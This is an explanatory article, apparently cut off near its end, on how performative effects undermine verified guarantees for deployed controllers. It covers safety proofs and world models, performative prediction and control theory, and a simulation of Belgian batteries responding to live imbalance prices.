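# When a deployed AI controller changes the behaviour it was verified against

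## What a controller's guarantee assumes about the people around it

A controller is a program that observes a system and repeatedly chooses actions, prices or instructions to steer it. A thermostat is a very small controller, while larger ones time traffic signals, drive cars, and help match the electricity that power stations feed into a grid to what customers draw from it. A controller's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Cai, Han and Cao (2024) use standard control theory notation to write the policy as a function π that takes the system's current state, x, and returns an action, u.

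Before engineers put an AI controller in charge of something dangerous or expensive, they try to show that it will behave acceptably. What happens to the grid or the road depends on both the controller and everything it is connected to, so they check the controller against a model of its surroundings. In power, traffic and driving, those surroundings include people and firms who can see what the controller does and often have something to gain from it. They may change their behaviour once the controller is running, and the engineers' check may then apply to a system that no longer exists.

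### The form of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on safety proofs for AI systems, sets out the parts of such a check. The specification is a mathematical description of which outcomes are acceptable, for example that a car never strikes a pedestrian. The world model is a mathematical description of the controlled system and its surroundings, good enough to predict what would happen if the controller took a given action. A verifier, such as a proof-checking program or a statistical procedure, uses both to produce a guarantee, which is a proved or statistically supported claim that the controlled system meets its specification, given the world model. The strongest form of guarantee is a proof that covers every possible input. A weaker form is an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

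Every guarantee about outcomes depends on a world model. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, engineers can verify only relations between a program's inputs and its outputs. For example, they might prove that the program orders more generation whenever the measured shortage exceeds 50 megawatts (MW). To prove that the order keeps the lights on, they also need a description of the generators, the lines and the customers. The guarantee is therefore that the specification holds if the world model does. A correct proof makes that conditional statement certain, but it doesn't show that the world model is accurate. Testing does not avoid this problem, because test results carry over only to conditions that resemble those of the test.

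Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every method of making a system safe depends on beliefs about the world, so the condition is not peculiar to proofs, and that a world model at least puts those beliefs where people can inspect them. They also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and engineers have proved the specification for n steps, then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. For a controller that acts every half hour, 1,000 steps is about three weeks, and if ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability over that period is only 37 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, since a wrong model need not lead to a violation. But someone has to supply ε, and a past error rate is a poor basis for it if the people in the model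 are about to change what they do.

Better proof-finding tools will not settle that question either. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme on verified AI, Nora Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will then have to audit carefully.

### A guarantee for a 100 MW shortage

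A small invented example shows how an assumption about people enters a proof. A grid is short by 100 MW, and the underlying shortage persists. The controller has a simple policy: in every interval it publishes the imbalance that still remains, so that the owners of batteries can help. A positive number means a shortage and a negative number a surplus. The batteries respond to the last published value, x. For every megawatt of published shortage they deliver g megawatts in the next interval, and for every megawatt of published surplus they absorb g. The next imbalance is therefore

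x(next) = 100 − g·x

The first value is 100, because nobody has yet responded to anything. The specification is that x stays within 100 MW either way.

This world model represents people only through the number g. Suppose the engineers measure how the existing batteries respond and find g = 0.5. The published values then run 100, 50, 75, 62.5 and settle near 66.7, the only value that the equation returns unchanged. If x is between 0 and 100, then 100 − 0.5x is between 50 and 100, so a system that starts at 100 always stays between 0 and 100. With this guarantee proved, the engineers deploy the controller.

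Responding to the published figure turns out to be profitable. It also stays profitable, since with g = 0.5 the imbalance never falls below 50 MW, and anyone with another battery can sell into the gap. Investors build more batteries, and g rises to 1.2. The next time a shortage of 100 MW appears, the grid behaves like this:

| Interval | Imbalance with g = 0.5 (MW) | Imbalance with g = 1.2 (MW) |
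|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | −20 |
| 2 | 75 | 124 |
| 3 | 62.5 | −48.8 |
| 4 | 68.75 | 158.6 |

The larger fleet delivers 120 MW against a shortage of 100 and leaves a surplus of 20. The controller publishes the surplus, the batteries absorb 24 MW in response, and the underlying shortage of 100 becomes 124. The specification fails in this second interval. Each later swing, measured from the balance point at about 45.5 MW, is 1.2 times as large as the last. The equation puts no limit on this growth, though real batteries would run empty or full. Each battery owner did what the published figure gave them reason to do, and none misbehaved.

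The proof for g = 0.5 is still correct, but it no longer describes the system.

### Performative effects

The rise in g is a performative effect: a change in the controlled system's behaviour caused by deploying the policy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020), using it for predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict, and Cai and colleagues extended the idea to controllers. A survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes the phenomenon as a shift in the data in response to deploying a model. Such a shift need not be harmful. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, and the prediction comes true partly because the platform made it.

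In ordinary feedback, the controller changes the state of the grid in ways the equation already describes. This is what happens when the batteries discharge and the published value drops from 100 to 50. Cai and colleagues make the same distinction. In the standard linear model of control theory, the next state is a fixed matrix multiplied by the current state, plus the effect of the action, plus noise. The controller alters the state at every step but never the matrix. In their performative version, the matrix depends on which policy is in operation. The battery example fits this version because −g, which corresponds to the matrix, changed.

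Some changes would have happened with or without the controller. A windless week might raise the underlying shortage from 100 MW to 150 MW, or battery cells might become so cheap that households would buy them anyway. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the founding paper, note that data can shift over time for many reasons and that their field isolates only the effect of deployment. To identify that effect, one must ask whether g would have risen if nobody had deployed this policy. Often it would have risen, but by less. People buy new batteries both because cells are cheaper and because they can earn money from the published figure, and a log of megawatts does not record why anyone bought one. Perdomo and colleagues observe that practitioners who ignore a performative effect see it as unexplained drift, and routinely respond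 by retraining the model on newer data.

Plain modelling error is the easiest to tell apart in principle. If g had been 1.2 all along and the engineers had misread their meters, their guarantee would have been invalid from the first day, and better measurement would have exposed the error. In the example, they correctly measured g as 0.5, and it changed because of what they did next.

Participants can cause a performative effect in two ways, and the difference matters to anyone writing a world model. One is reaction, in which participants respond to the controller's actions by a fixed rule. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it, and the route fills up. The drivers' rule, to take whichever road the service shows as clear, does not change. A designer who leaves this rule out of the model will mispredict the traffic,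 but because the rule is fixed, the designer can measure it and add it to the model, after which the drivers' response is ordinary feedback. The batteries' response at g = 0.5 is a reaction of this kind.

Adaptation means that participants change the rule by which they respond, for example by learning, investing or gaming the system. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a case from automated driving. If a vehicle covers a million miles and its test driver never has to intervene, engineers may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. (The conventional 95 per cent bound would be nearer three in a million.) If human drivers then grow used to automated vehicles and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold, even though the vehicle has not changed and the test record is genuine. To cover this, a world model would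 have to describe how drivers revise their habits, not just a habit measured at one time.

### Why records from before deployment do not contain the second value of g

More data from the existing fleet would not have helped the engineers in the battery example. Every entry in a year of records would fit g = 0.5, and a second year would only narrow the margin of error around 0.5. Two grids could have identical records up to the day of deployment and still respond differently afterwards. In one, investors have money ready and will build as soon as the published figure makes new batteries profitable, so g will reach 1.2. In the other, planning rules block new batteries, so g will stay at 0.5. No statistical method can tell the two grids apart from these records, because they differ only in how they will respond to profits that do not yet exist.

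A trial run is of limited help. It publishes real figures, so it can measure how existing batteries react, but a three-month trial gives an investor little reason to buy equipment that lasts ten years.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data produced under one deployed predictive model do not, in general, show how another would perform once deployed. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, a 2022 paper on the causal effects of predictions, explains this in terms of causal inference. Deploying a model counts as an intervention, which replaces part of the process that produced the outcomes in past data.

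Economists made this argument much earlier. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to estimating equations for an economy from past data and then using them to compare policies. The equations summarise decisions people made under the old policy, so a new policy changes the equations, however well they fitted before. Charles Goodhart had made a similar point in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), drawing on British experience with monetary control. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

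Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, calls Goodhart more pessimistic than Lucas, because Lucas's approach still lets forecasters model how people choose their rules and work out which rule they would choose under the new policy. For the battery grid, this means asking what a battery costs, what a published megawatt earns, and at what fleet size the next investor would lose money. The answer might well be g = 1.2, but it would depend on a theory of investors, whose assumptions about what investors know and how far ahead they look would become part of the "if" in the guarantee.

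Engineers can also verify the controller against a range of values of g instead of predicting one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model may assign each person a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should check the specification against all of them. If x lies between 0 and 100 and g lies anywhere between 0 and 1, then 100 − g·x also lies between 0 and 100, so the one-line proof covers every such g, even one that changes from interval to interval. The guarantee would therefore still hold if the fleet grew to g = 0.9. If g is above 1, the system eventually violates the specification, so no proof is possible and the engineers would have to change the policy, perhaps by publishing only half of the imbalance. With g at 1.2, that would reduce the effective response to 0.6. But the new policy would also change what battery owners earn, so the engineers would again not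 know which g it leads to.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system that bear on the specification. By that standard, the model should have included the growth of the battery fleet from the beginning, and a guarantee for g = 0.5 alone was incomplete. The standard seems right, but meeting it requires knowledge that the records lack.

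The remaining safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs, which Ammann includes among the programme's aims. Monitoring software would check whether incoming observations still fit the mathematical model of the environment. In the example, a monitor comparing the expected 50 MW with the observed −20 MW after the first interval could raise the alarm one interval before the imbalance reached 124 MW. Whether that is enough time depends on what the operator can do in one interval with the batteries already connected.

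## The mathematics of a system that depends on its controller

An engineer who expects deployment to change the surroundings can model this by making the data depend on the policy. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model or policy. Once an operator deploys θ, the resulting observations follow a probability distribution that Perdomo and colleagues write as D(θ). Ordinary machine learning assumes the same distribution whatever the operator deploys, whereas here each θ may have its own. D itself stays fixed, so deploying the same θ in two different years must produce the same distribution both times. D can therefore include adaptation, such as investors building batteries, but only if people always settle into the same behaviour under the same policy.

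R(θ | φ) is the average loss of policy θ on the data that arise when the operator has deployed policy φ. The loss is whatever the designer wants to keep small, such as forecast error or running cost. The performative risk of θ is R(θ | θ), its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A policy θ* is performatively stable if no other θ has a lower R(θ | θ*). It is then the best policy for the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives θ* again. A policy is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all policies, taking into account how the data change in response to each one.

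### How a stable policy can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. The coin carries a label X, either +1 or −1. The model forecasts that it will land heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Under squared-error loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

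With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable value of θ is 0.25 and the optimal value is 0.333. A model that starts at θ = 0 and retrains after each deployment moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. At 0.25, it accurately gives a coin labelled +1 a 75 per cent chance of heads, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model gives the same coin an 83 per cent chance, but the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. Its error is still lower, at 0.1833, because the overstated forecast pushes the coin further from 50–50 and makes the outcome easier to predict. An operator who searches for the performatively optimal policy is therefore looking for ways to change people's behaviour as well as predict it.

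The difference in error is small in this case, but it can be large. Suppose that a grid operator installs equipment for shifting customers' demand, on a scale θ from 0 to 1, and customers offer an amount z of demand to shift. The equipment costs θ²/2 and saves θz. Customers join in proportion to what they see installed, so z = 0.8θ. An operator who takes the last observed z as given will choose θ = z, because that minimises the cost for that z. Starting from full installation, this invented scheme runs as follows:

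| Round | Equipment θ | Demand offered z | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.410 | 0.079 |

The scheme shrinks towards θ = 0, which is the only stable setting. At θ = 0 there is no equipment, so no customers join, and equipment is worthless without customers. This setting is also the worst, since the net saving is 0.3θ². Leaving θ at 1 would have saved 0.3 in every round. In each round, the operator chose correctly given the data from the round before.

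### When retraining settles

Whether retraining converges depends on the sensitivity of D, which bounds how far the data shift for a given change of policy. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if moving θ by a distance r moves the distribution by at most εr. They measure the distribution's movement by the earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

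The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex and smooth. Strong convexity, with constant γ, means that the slope of the loss rises at a rate of at least γ as θ moves, so the loss has a single minimum. Smoothness, with constant β, means that the slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data. Retraining then converges to a unique stable point whenever ε < γ/β.

If two deployed models differ by r, their data differ by at most εr, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεr. Since the slope rises at a rate of at least γ, the minimum moves by at most βεr/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two candidates by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the candidates converge to the stable point. In the equipment scheme, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.8, so the condition holds and each round shrinks θ by a factor of exactly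 0.8. The theorem thus applies to a scheme that converges on its worst setting. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the performative risk can be concave, curving the wrong way for a minimum, even when εβ/γ is below 1.

Stable and optimal points also provably lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the rate at which the loss changes with the data. This bound is useful when ε is small. In the equipment scheme, it is 1.6 on a scale only 1 long, so it doesn't narrow down how far apart the points can be.

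Perdomo and colleagues show by example that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the convergence theorem's assumptions is dropped. They also give a case with no stable point, which can be read as drivers deciding whether to take a road after seeing a congestion forecast. If the forecast chance of congestion is ½ or more, every driver avoids the road and it stays clear; otherwise they all take it and it jams. Retraining therefore alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0. This case violates the sensitivity assumption, because a tiny change in the forecast near ½ can change every driver's choice.

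Stability has some value for verification, apart from performance. If engineers fit a world model to data from a stable policy and then optimise against that model, they get the same policy back, so the model and the policy match. Stability by definition does not determine whether the system meets its specification.

### Responses that build up over several deployments

The map D(θ) treats the population's response to a policy as immediate. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj removed this assumption in a 2022 paper on stateful performative prediction. Cai and colleagues summarise the idea as D(next) = f(D(now), θ), where the new distribution depends on both the policy θ and the current distribution, which reflects earlier policies. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) describes this line of work as one in which the distribution gradually settles at D(θ).

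A gradual response makes trials misleading. If a quarter of the remaining change happens after each deployment, an observer sees 25 per cent of the eventual response after one deployment, 68 per cent after four and 90 per cent after eight. A gradual response also makes a decline harder to notice. If customers in the equipment scheme moved only a quarter of the way towards 0.8θ each time, θ would fall by 5 per cent a round instead of 20 per cent. The scheme would still end at zero, but an operator could easily attribute a 5 per cent drop to the weather.

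The rule f stays fixed here, as D did before. The stateful theory can describe people who learn slowly, as long as they always learn the same way.

### Performative control

With a controller, the observations come in sequence, and each one depends on how people behaved earlier in the same run. Cai and colleagues developed performative control for this setting. Their system is

x(t+1) = A(t)x(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

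where x is the state, u is the action, w is a random disturbance such as an unexpected load, and the matrix B determines how actions move the state. The policy-dependent matrix is A(t) = A + Δ(t), where A is fixed and Δ(t) is a random perturbation whose distribution changes with the policy.

The controller follows a disturbance-action policy,

u(t) = −Kx(t) + M₁w(t−1) + … + M_H w(t−H)

The engineers choose K in advance so that, without perturbations or disturbances, the state would shrink back towards zero. They then tune only M, the matrices that set how strongly the controller corrects for each of the last H disturbances. For any given perturbations and disturbances, the state is linear in M, so a cost that is convex in states and actions is also convex in M, which keeps the optimisation manageable. Tuning K directly would lose this convexity, because the state after several steps depends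 on powers of K.

The controller must know the past disturbances to use the policy. The algorithm computes each one by subtracting A(t)x(t) and Bu(t) from the next state, so it must observe A(t) at every step. This is a demanding requirement because a grid operator who sees only megawatts, for example, has no direct measurement of how customers have changed the dynamics.

The performatively stable control solution, M_PS, is the M that minimises the expected total cost over T steps when the perturbation distributions are held fixed at those M_PS induces. The optimal solution minimises the same cost while letting the distributions change with M. Cai and colleagues do not pursue it because that problem is usually non-convex and hard to solve. Their controller, like the equipment scheme, could therefore settle at a point that is stable but performs poorly.

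Each step of the run has its own sensitivity, ε(t), which bounds how far the distribution of Δ(t) moves per unit change in M. A unique stable solution exists, and repeated re-optimisation converges to it, if

ε(0)·[ν(1) + … + ν(T)] + ε(1)·[ν(2) + … + ν(T)] + … + ε(T−1)·ν(T) < μ̃

The weights ν grow with the size that the state could reach, and μ̃ is the strong convexity of the total cost in M. Like ε < γ/β, the condition compares how strongly the data shift with the curvature that limits how far the minimum moves in response. Some of that curvature comes from noise, because M acts only on disturbances. Without them, every M would give the same total cost, so μ̃ is proportional to a lower bound on their variance. It also falls with the tenth power of κ, a number of at least 1 used to define how well K stabilises the system. Doubling κ makes μ̃ 1,024 times smaller, so many systems that would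 settle in practice probably don't meet the condition.

Early sensitivities weigh more because early perturbations have longer to act. Leaving out disturbances and corrections, and writing a for A − BK, the state after three steps is

x(3) = (a + Δ(2))·(a + Δ(1))·(a + Δ(0))·x(0)

The perturbation Δ(0) affects every later state of the run, while the last perturbation affects only the final state. In a 60-step run with all weights equal to 1, ε(0) would count 60 times and ε(59) once.

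How much the order matters depends on the system's stability. If K keeps the state shrinking whatever the perturbations do, Cai and colleagues show that it is enough for the plain sum of the sensitivities to stay below a threshold. This simpler test in effect treats every step as an early one. If the perturbed matrices can instead enlarge the state by a factor of at least ζ > 1 at each step, the condition can hold only if ε(t) is below a constant divided by ζ^(T−t) − 1. For ζ = 1.1 and 60 steps, the limit on the first sensitivity is about 3,000 times tighter than on the last. Participants who are slow to notice a new policy would make the condition easier to meet, since their early sensitivities would be small. They would help less in later runs, because they would already know how the controller behaves.

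Cai and colleagues also give a way to find M_PS. The controller runs for T steps with its current M, computes the slope of the cost while ignoring M's influence on the perturbations, adjusts M slightly and runs again. After N runs, the expected squared distance to M_PS is of order 1/N, so cutting the distance to a tenth takes about 100 times as many runs.

A simulation tested the method on an investor who trades ten stocks over 60 days and adjusts the portfolio 1,000 times. It used the same 60 sensitivities, ranging from about 0.0000001 to 0.136, in ascending, descending and random order. When the dynamics were stable, the squared distance to M_PS fell as 1/N in all three orders. When they were unstable, the descending and random orders diverged and cost far more than the ascending one. In a mixed case, all three converged.

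These results agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence about markets or people. Cai and colleagues motivate the example with famous investors whose choices sway the public, but the simulation does not model the public. The matrix depends on the policy only because a portfolio's growth depends on its weights. The simulation also uses 1,000 runs of 60 trading days, which would take a real investor about 240 years. The published procedure for generating the stocks' volatilities is puzzling too. It centres each volatility on log ε(t), which is about −2 or lower for every sensitivity in the list, and then clips the result to between −0.6 and 0.6. Nearly every value would therefore be −0.6, whatever the order of the sensitivities. Either the procedure contains a misprint or something else produced the difference between the arrangements.

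The theory's assumptions are a more serious limitation. The perturbation Δ(t) must average zero, so the theory allows deployment to make people's behaviour more or less erratic but not to make their average response stronger. In the 100 MW example, the growth of the battery fleet changed the average. Cai and colleagues reply that one can absorb a non-zero average into A and choose a new K. That works if the engineers know the average and it is the same for every policy. If the average changes with M, the supposedly fixed part of the system depends on the policy, and the proof does not cover that case.

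The theory also holds B and the distribution of w fixed. For a controller that acts through prices, B includes the customers' response to a price, so B changes if the policy leads customers to watch prices. Cai and colleagues leave this case to future work because the control action could then become nonlinear in M.

The theorem concerns expected cost and does not bound the probability of harm. Suppose one policy costs 10 in every run, while another costs 5 in 99 runs out of 100 and 405 in the remaining one. The second has the lower average, 9, so minimising expected cost selects it even if 405 stands for a blackout. One lemma in the paper does guarantee a cap on the size of the state, but it assumes that the perturbation at each step never exceeds a known limit. This resembles proving a specification for a whole range of battery responses. The engineers must know the limit beforehand for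 every policy they might deploy, and if the limits are too wide, the cap grows exponentially with time.

### Learning controllers and jumps in behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards by trial and error. The problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In performative reinforcement learning, which Debmalya Mandal and two colleagues introduced in 2023, the rewards and probabilities also depend on the deployed policy. Unlike performative control, it does not require linear dynamics, but the theory covers only finite sets of states and actions. Mandal and colleagues proved that a modified form of repeated optimisation converges to a stable policy if the rewards and probabilities are not too sensitive to the deployed policy.

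In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks how much of this sensitivity assumption is necessary, since opponents in a game may switch abruptly from one response to another. Farina and Perdomo had shown that, for predictions, one can drop the assumption by choosing at random among several models. On the road with no stable forecast, for example, an operator who forecasts 0.5 on half the days and 0.499 on the others gets a clear road on half the days and a jam on the rest. The best single forecast for those same outcomes would lower the average squared error by only about 0.0005. A randomised controller takes more work to verify, because every policy in the mixture will run on some days and must therefore meet the specification.

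Randomising helps less when actions also influence which states come next. Mandal separates local from global stability. A mixture of policies is locally stable if no alternative improves on it when states are weighted by how often the deployed policies visit them. Global stability instead uses the states that the alternative itself would reach. An algorithm can attain local stability without any sensitivity assumption. But Mandal constructs a chain of states, leading to a permanent state worth either 1 or 0, for which a locally stable policy exists and no mixture comes within a fixed distance of global stability. A policy can therefore be locally stable even when a better one exists, if the benefits of the better policy lie in states that the present controller hardly ever visits.

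If the transition probabilities vary by no more than ε_P across policies, the mixture can come within order dε_P/(1 − d)³ of global stability, where d is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. When the learner has data only from its own trajectories, no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order dε_P/(1 − d). For d = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the largest possible total discounted reward is 100. Ignoring constants, the first bound is then 990,000ε_P, which is informative only if ε_P is below about 0.0001, and few human populations are likely to respond so little to a change in the controller's policy.

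### Anticipating the response

He and colleagues aim for more than stability. In their model, each person has a state, such as a political opinion, that depends on its previous value and the current decision. In their example, a party adjusts its platform to please voters, but the platform also changes the voters' opinions. A party that re-optimises after each new poll treats the latest opinions as fixed. Their algorithm adds a term for how changing the platform would shift the eventual distribution of opinions.

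In the equipment scheme, this term reverses the operator's decision. When z = 0.8θ, an operator who takes z as given calculates a cost slope of θ − z = 0.2θ and cuts back. Including the customers' response adds −0.8θ, so the full slope is −0.6θ and the operator should expand.

The algorithm also requires more knowledge, namely the sensitivity of the settled distribution to the decision, which He and colleagues say one can learn from data under suitable conditions. They prove that the average squared slope falls at a rate of 1/√T over T iterations, so the decision approaches a point where the full slope is zero. Such a point need not be the best one. In the equipment scheme, for example, the full slope is zero at θ = 0. They also assume that individuals do not influence one another, which would not hold for drivers on one road or batteries in one market.

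### Constraints on harm

Two papers from 2026 add constraints to decision-dependent optimisation, the general name for problems in which the decision changes the distribution of the uncertain quantities. *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Lauand and Dall'Anese, 2026) considers a networked system, such as a power grid, whose users respond to the control signal. The algorithm attaches a penalty to each constraint, raises the penalty when measurements show a violation, and adjusts the controls against the penalised cost. It tracks a performatively stable solution with a bounded average error if a ratio similar to εβ/γ is below 1.

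They simulate a virtual power plant, a group of small generators and loads that one operator runs together. It has three solar units, three loads that respond to price incentives and three that the operator cannot control. The power at the grid connection must match a target on average, and its expected squared deviation must stay below 0.3. Over 10,000 steps, the controls settle near the stable solution and follow it as conditions change. The theorem does not explain this success, because it requires a ratio below 1 and the settings given make that ratio at least 60. The simulation suggests that the condition is far stricter than necessary, but it does not show what would protect a real plant.

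The constraints also hold only in expectation. By Chebyshev's inequality, a limit of 0.3 on the average squared deviation means that the deviation reaches 1.5 at most 13 per cent of the time. But the method does not quite enforce the limit. It adds a small term that holds the penalties down, so an active constraint ends up slightly violated.

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) comes closer to a bound on harm. It requires the probability of a violation to stay below a tolerance, under the distribution of responses that the decision itself produces. The procedure deploys a decision, collects a sample of responses, and then deploys the new decision that minimises the objective among those that would have been acceptable for every response in the sample. If the decision has one adjustable quantity, 90 independent responses are enough to say with 99 per cent confidence that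 the new decision would violate the requirement at most 5 per cent of the time.

That figure describes the new decision while people are still responding to the old one. Zhu and Han argue that the decisions eventually converge, so that the difference disappears. Their proof assumes that the procedure approaches the cheapest decision within the tolerance as the sample grows, which looks doubtful. If reserves must exceed a demand that is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cheapest decision with a 5 per cent tolerance is to hold 0.95, but a procedure that covers every sampled demand approaches 1. The error in this case is on the cautious side, but it means that the convergence theorem does not apply as stated.

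Another of their assumptions gives a bound for the decisions along the way. They suppose that changing the deployed decision by a distance r changes the probability of a violation by at most L·r, for any decision that one might evaluate. It follows that a new decision with a violation rate of at most p among people used to the old one will have a rate of at most

p + L·r

once people have responded to it. If p is 5 per cent, L is 0.5 and the decision moves by 0.2, the bound rises to 15 per cent. Small updates thus preserve most of a guarantee, an idea that also underlies the conformal guarantees for automated vehicles discussed below. The engineers still need a value for L before they deploy, and samples collected under a single policy cannot supply one.

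## Batteries that respond to a grid operator's live imbalance price

The invented grid in the earlier example published its remaining shortage so that battery owners could help. Grid operators in Belgium and the Netherlands do much the same. The Dutch grid has had large swings as a result, and a simulation of the Belgian grid suggests that too many batteries would cause them there too. Switzerland changed its pricing in 2026 and has so far had better results.

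### Why firms depart from their schedules

Generation on a grid has to match consumption at every moment. The transmission system operator, the company that runs the high-voltage network, closes any gap with reserves. These are power stations, batteries and large consumers whose owners have offered to change their output or demand on request. Belgium's operator, Elia, recalculates every four seconds how much automatic reserve it needs and calls on slower manual reserves if the automatic ones run out. Owners set a price for each offer and the operator takes the cheapest first, so a larger imbalance costs more per megawatt-hour to correct.

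The operator recovers this money from balance responsible parties. According to *Balancing markets* by TenneT, the Dutch operator, every supplier or buyer with a grid connection must belong to such a party, which is financially responsible for the imbalances of everyone in its portfolio. Each party submits a schedule in advance. For every 15-minute settlement period, the operator calculates the difference between the party's scheduled and actual electricity, and the party settles that difference at the imbalance price.

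Most European countries apply a single imbalance price to both shortfalls and surpluses. If the grid is short of power and the price is €300 per megawatt-hour, a party that delivers 10 MW less than it scheduled for the whole quarter hour owes €750 for the missing 2.5 megawatt-hours, while a party that delivers 10 MW more receives €750. Anyone with a battery therefore has a reason to depart from schedule on purpose when doing so helps the grid. This practice is called passive, implicit or smart balancing.

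The battery owner can't know the final price until the quarter hour is over, because it depends on the whole quarter hour. Grid operators that want passive balancing reduce this uncertainty by publishing figures during the quarter hour. Elia publishes a provisional price every minute, with a two-minute delay. TenneT's *Balance delta* web page shows the reserves in use and their prices over the last 30 minutes. It is also updated every minute, with a delay of a few minutes.

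The owners respond to the published figure, their response changes the imbalance, and the operator then needs different reserves, which changes the next figure.

### A simulation of the Belgian grid

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop minute by minute for the whole of 2023, using Belgian records of imbalances and reserve offers. In each minute, the simulation adds the batteries' output to the historical imbalance and finds the cheapest reserves that cover the total. It then calculates a provisional price from all the reserves used so far in that quarter hour. The batteries receive this price two minutes later and respond to it.

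Each battery follows two price thresholds. It discharges at full power if the latest price is above the upper one, charges at full power if the price is below the lower one, and otherwise does nothing. Its stored energy and how often it can cycle are limited, and a full battery takes two hours to empty. Bruninx and colleagues divided the capacity among three groups of owners and fitted the thresholds to prices from 2022. Risk-neutral owners, with 20 per cent of the capacity, maximise average profit. Risk-averse owners, with another 20 per cent, care mostly about their results in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Owners of the remaining 60 per cent give average profit and worst-case results equal weight. No battery takes into account its own effect on the price or what the others are about to do.

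With 200 MW of batteries, Elia's balancing cost was about 12.5 per cent lower than with none. Beyond 200 MW the cost rose again, and from about 450 MW it was higher than with no batteries. The batteries were overshooting and turning shortages into surpluses, so Elia then had to use reserves in the other direction. Settlement payments did not fully cover the cost of those reserves.

The owners' profit per megawatt fell steeply up to about 200 MW and gradually after that, but it was still positive when Elia's costs rose above their starting level. Owners considering only their own profit would therefore have had no reason to stop responding. It is harder to say whether anyone would keep building batteries, because these profits exclude grid fees and the cost of the battery.

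The simulated owners keep the same thresholds all year, but real owners might well change theirs. Once the total reached 100 MW, the risk-averse group earned more than the middle group, perhaps because its higher thresholds kept it out of the periods when overshooting was likely. Owners who noticed this could raise their own thresholds, which would reduce the overshoots. But when Bruninx and colleagues gave 60 per cent of the capacity to risk-neutral owners, the vertical axis of the resulting cost graph ran to €5,000 per quarter hour, compared with €3,600 for the original mix. The 450 MW figure therefore depends heavily on who owns the batteries. The thresholds may also be a poor fit for 2023, which Elia described as the most recent year with normal conditions, because they come from 2022.

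### Smoothing the price

Elia has proposed two changes to its price formula, and Bruninx and colleagues tested both. Under the current formula, the price stays at a middle value while the imbalance is within 25 MW in either direction, because Elia does not want anyone to respond to such a small imbalance. In a larger shortage, the price jumps to the average price of the automatic reserves or the price of the most expensive manual reserve in use, whichever is higher. In a larger surplus, it jumps to the lower of the two corresponding prices.

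One proposal replaces the jump with a gradual change. The middle value gets a weight of

exp(−(imbalance/25)⁴)

which is 94 per cent at 12.5 MW, 37 per cent at 25 MW and less than 1 per cent at 37.5 MW. The other proposal averages the automatic and manual prices by volume, so that a small purchase from one very expensive reserve no longer sets the price for everybody.

With few batteries, costs were lower under the current formula and the gradual one than under the averaging formula, which was cheapest from 300 MW upwards. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that the averaging formula's milder prices reach fewer owners' thresholds for responding, which is a disadvantage while the grid needs more help but an advantage once it is getting too much. Smoothing the price did not remove the problem, since costs fell and then rose under all three formulas as more batteries were added.

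The simulation simplifies the real grid. It adjusts reserves once a minute rather than every four seconds, leaves out the reserves that Belgium can now use from neighbouring countries, and has only batteries respond to the imbalance price. The turning points at 200 and 450 MW are therefore approximate, but the reason for them does not depend on these details.

### Why quarter-hour averages hide the swings

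A simplified case shows how an unstable grid can look balanced. Suppose a grid is steadily short by 100 MW and its batteries can deliver 200 MW. The batteries discharge when the latest published figure shows a shortage and stop when it shows a surplus, but the figure is two minutes old. For the first two minutes, the batteries don't respond. They then discharge and create a surplus of 100 MW. Two minutes later, the surplus appears in the published figure, the batteries stop, and the shortage returns.

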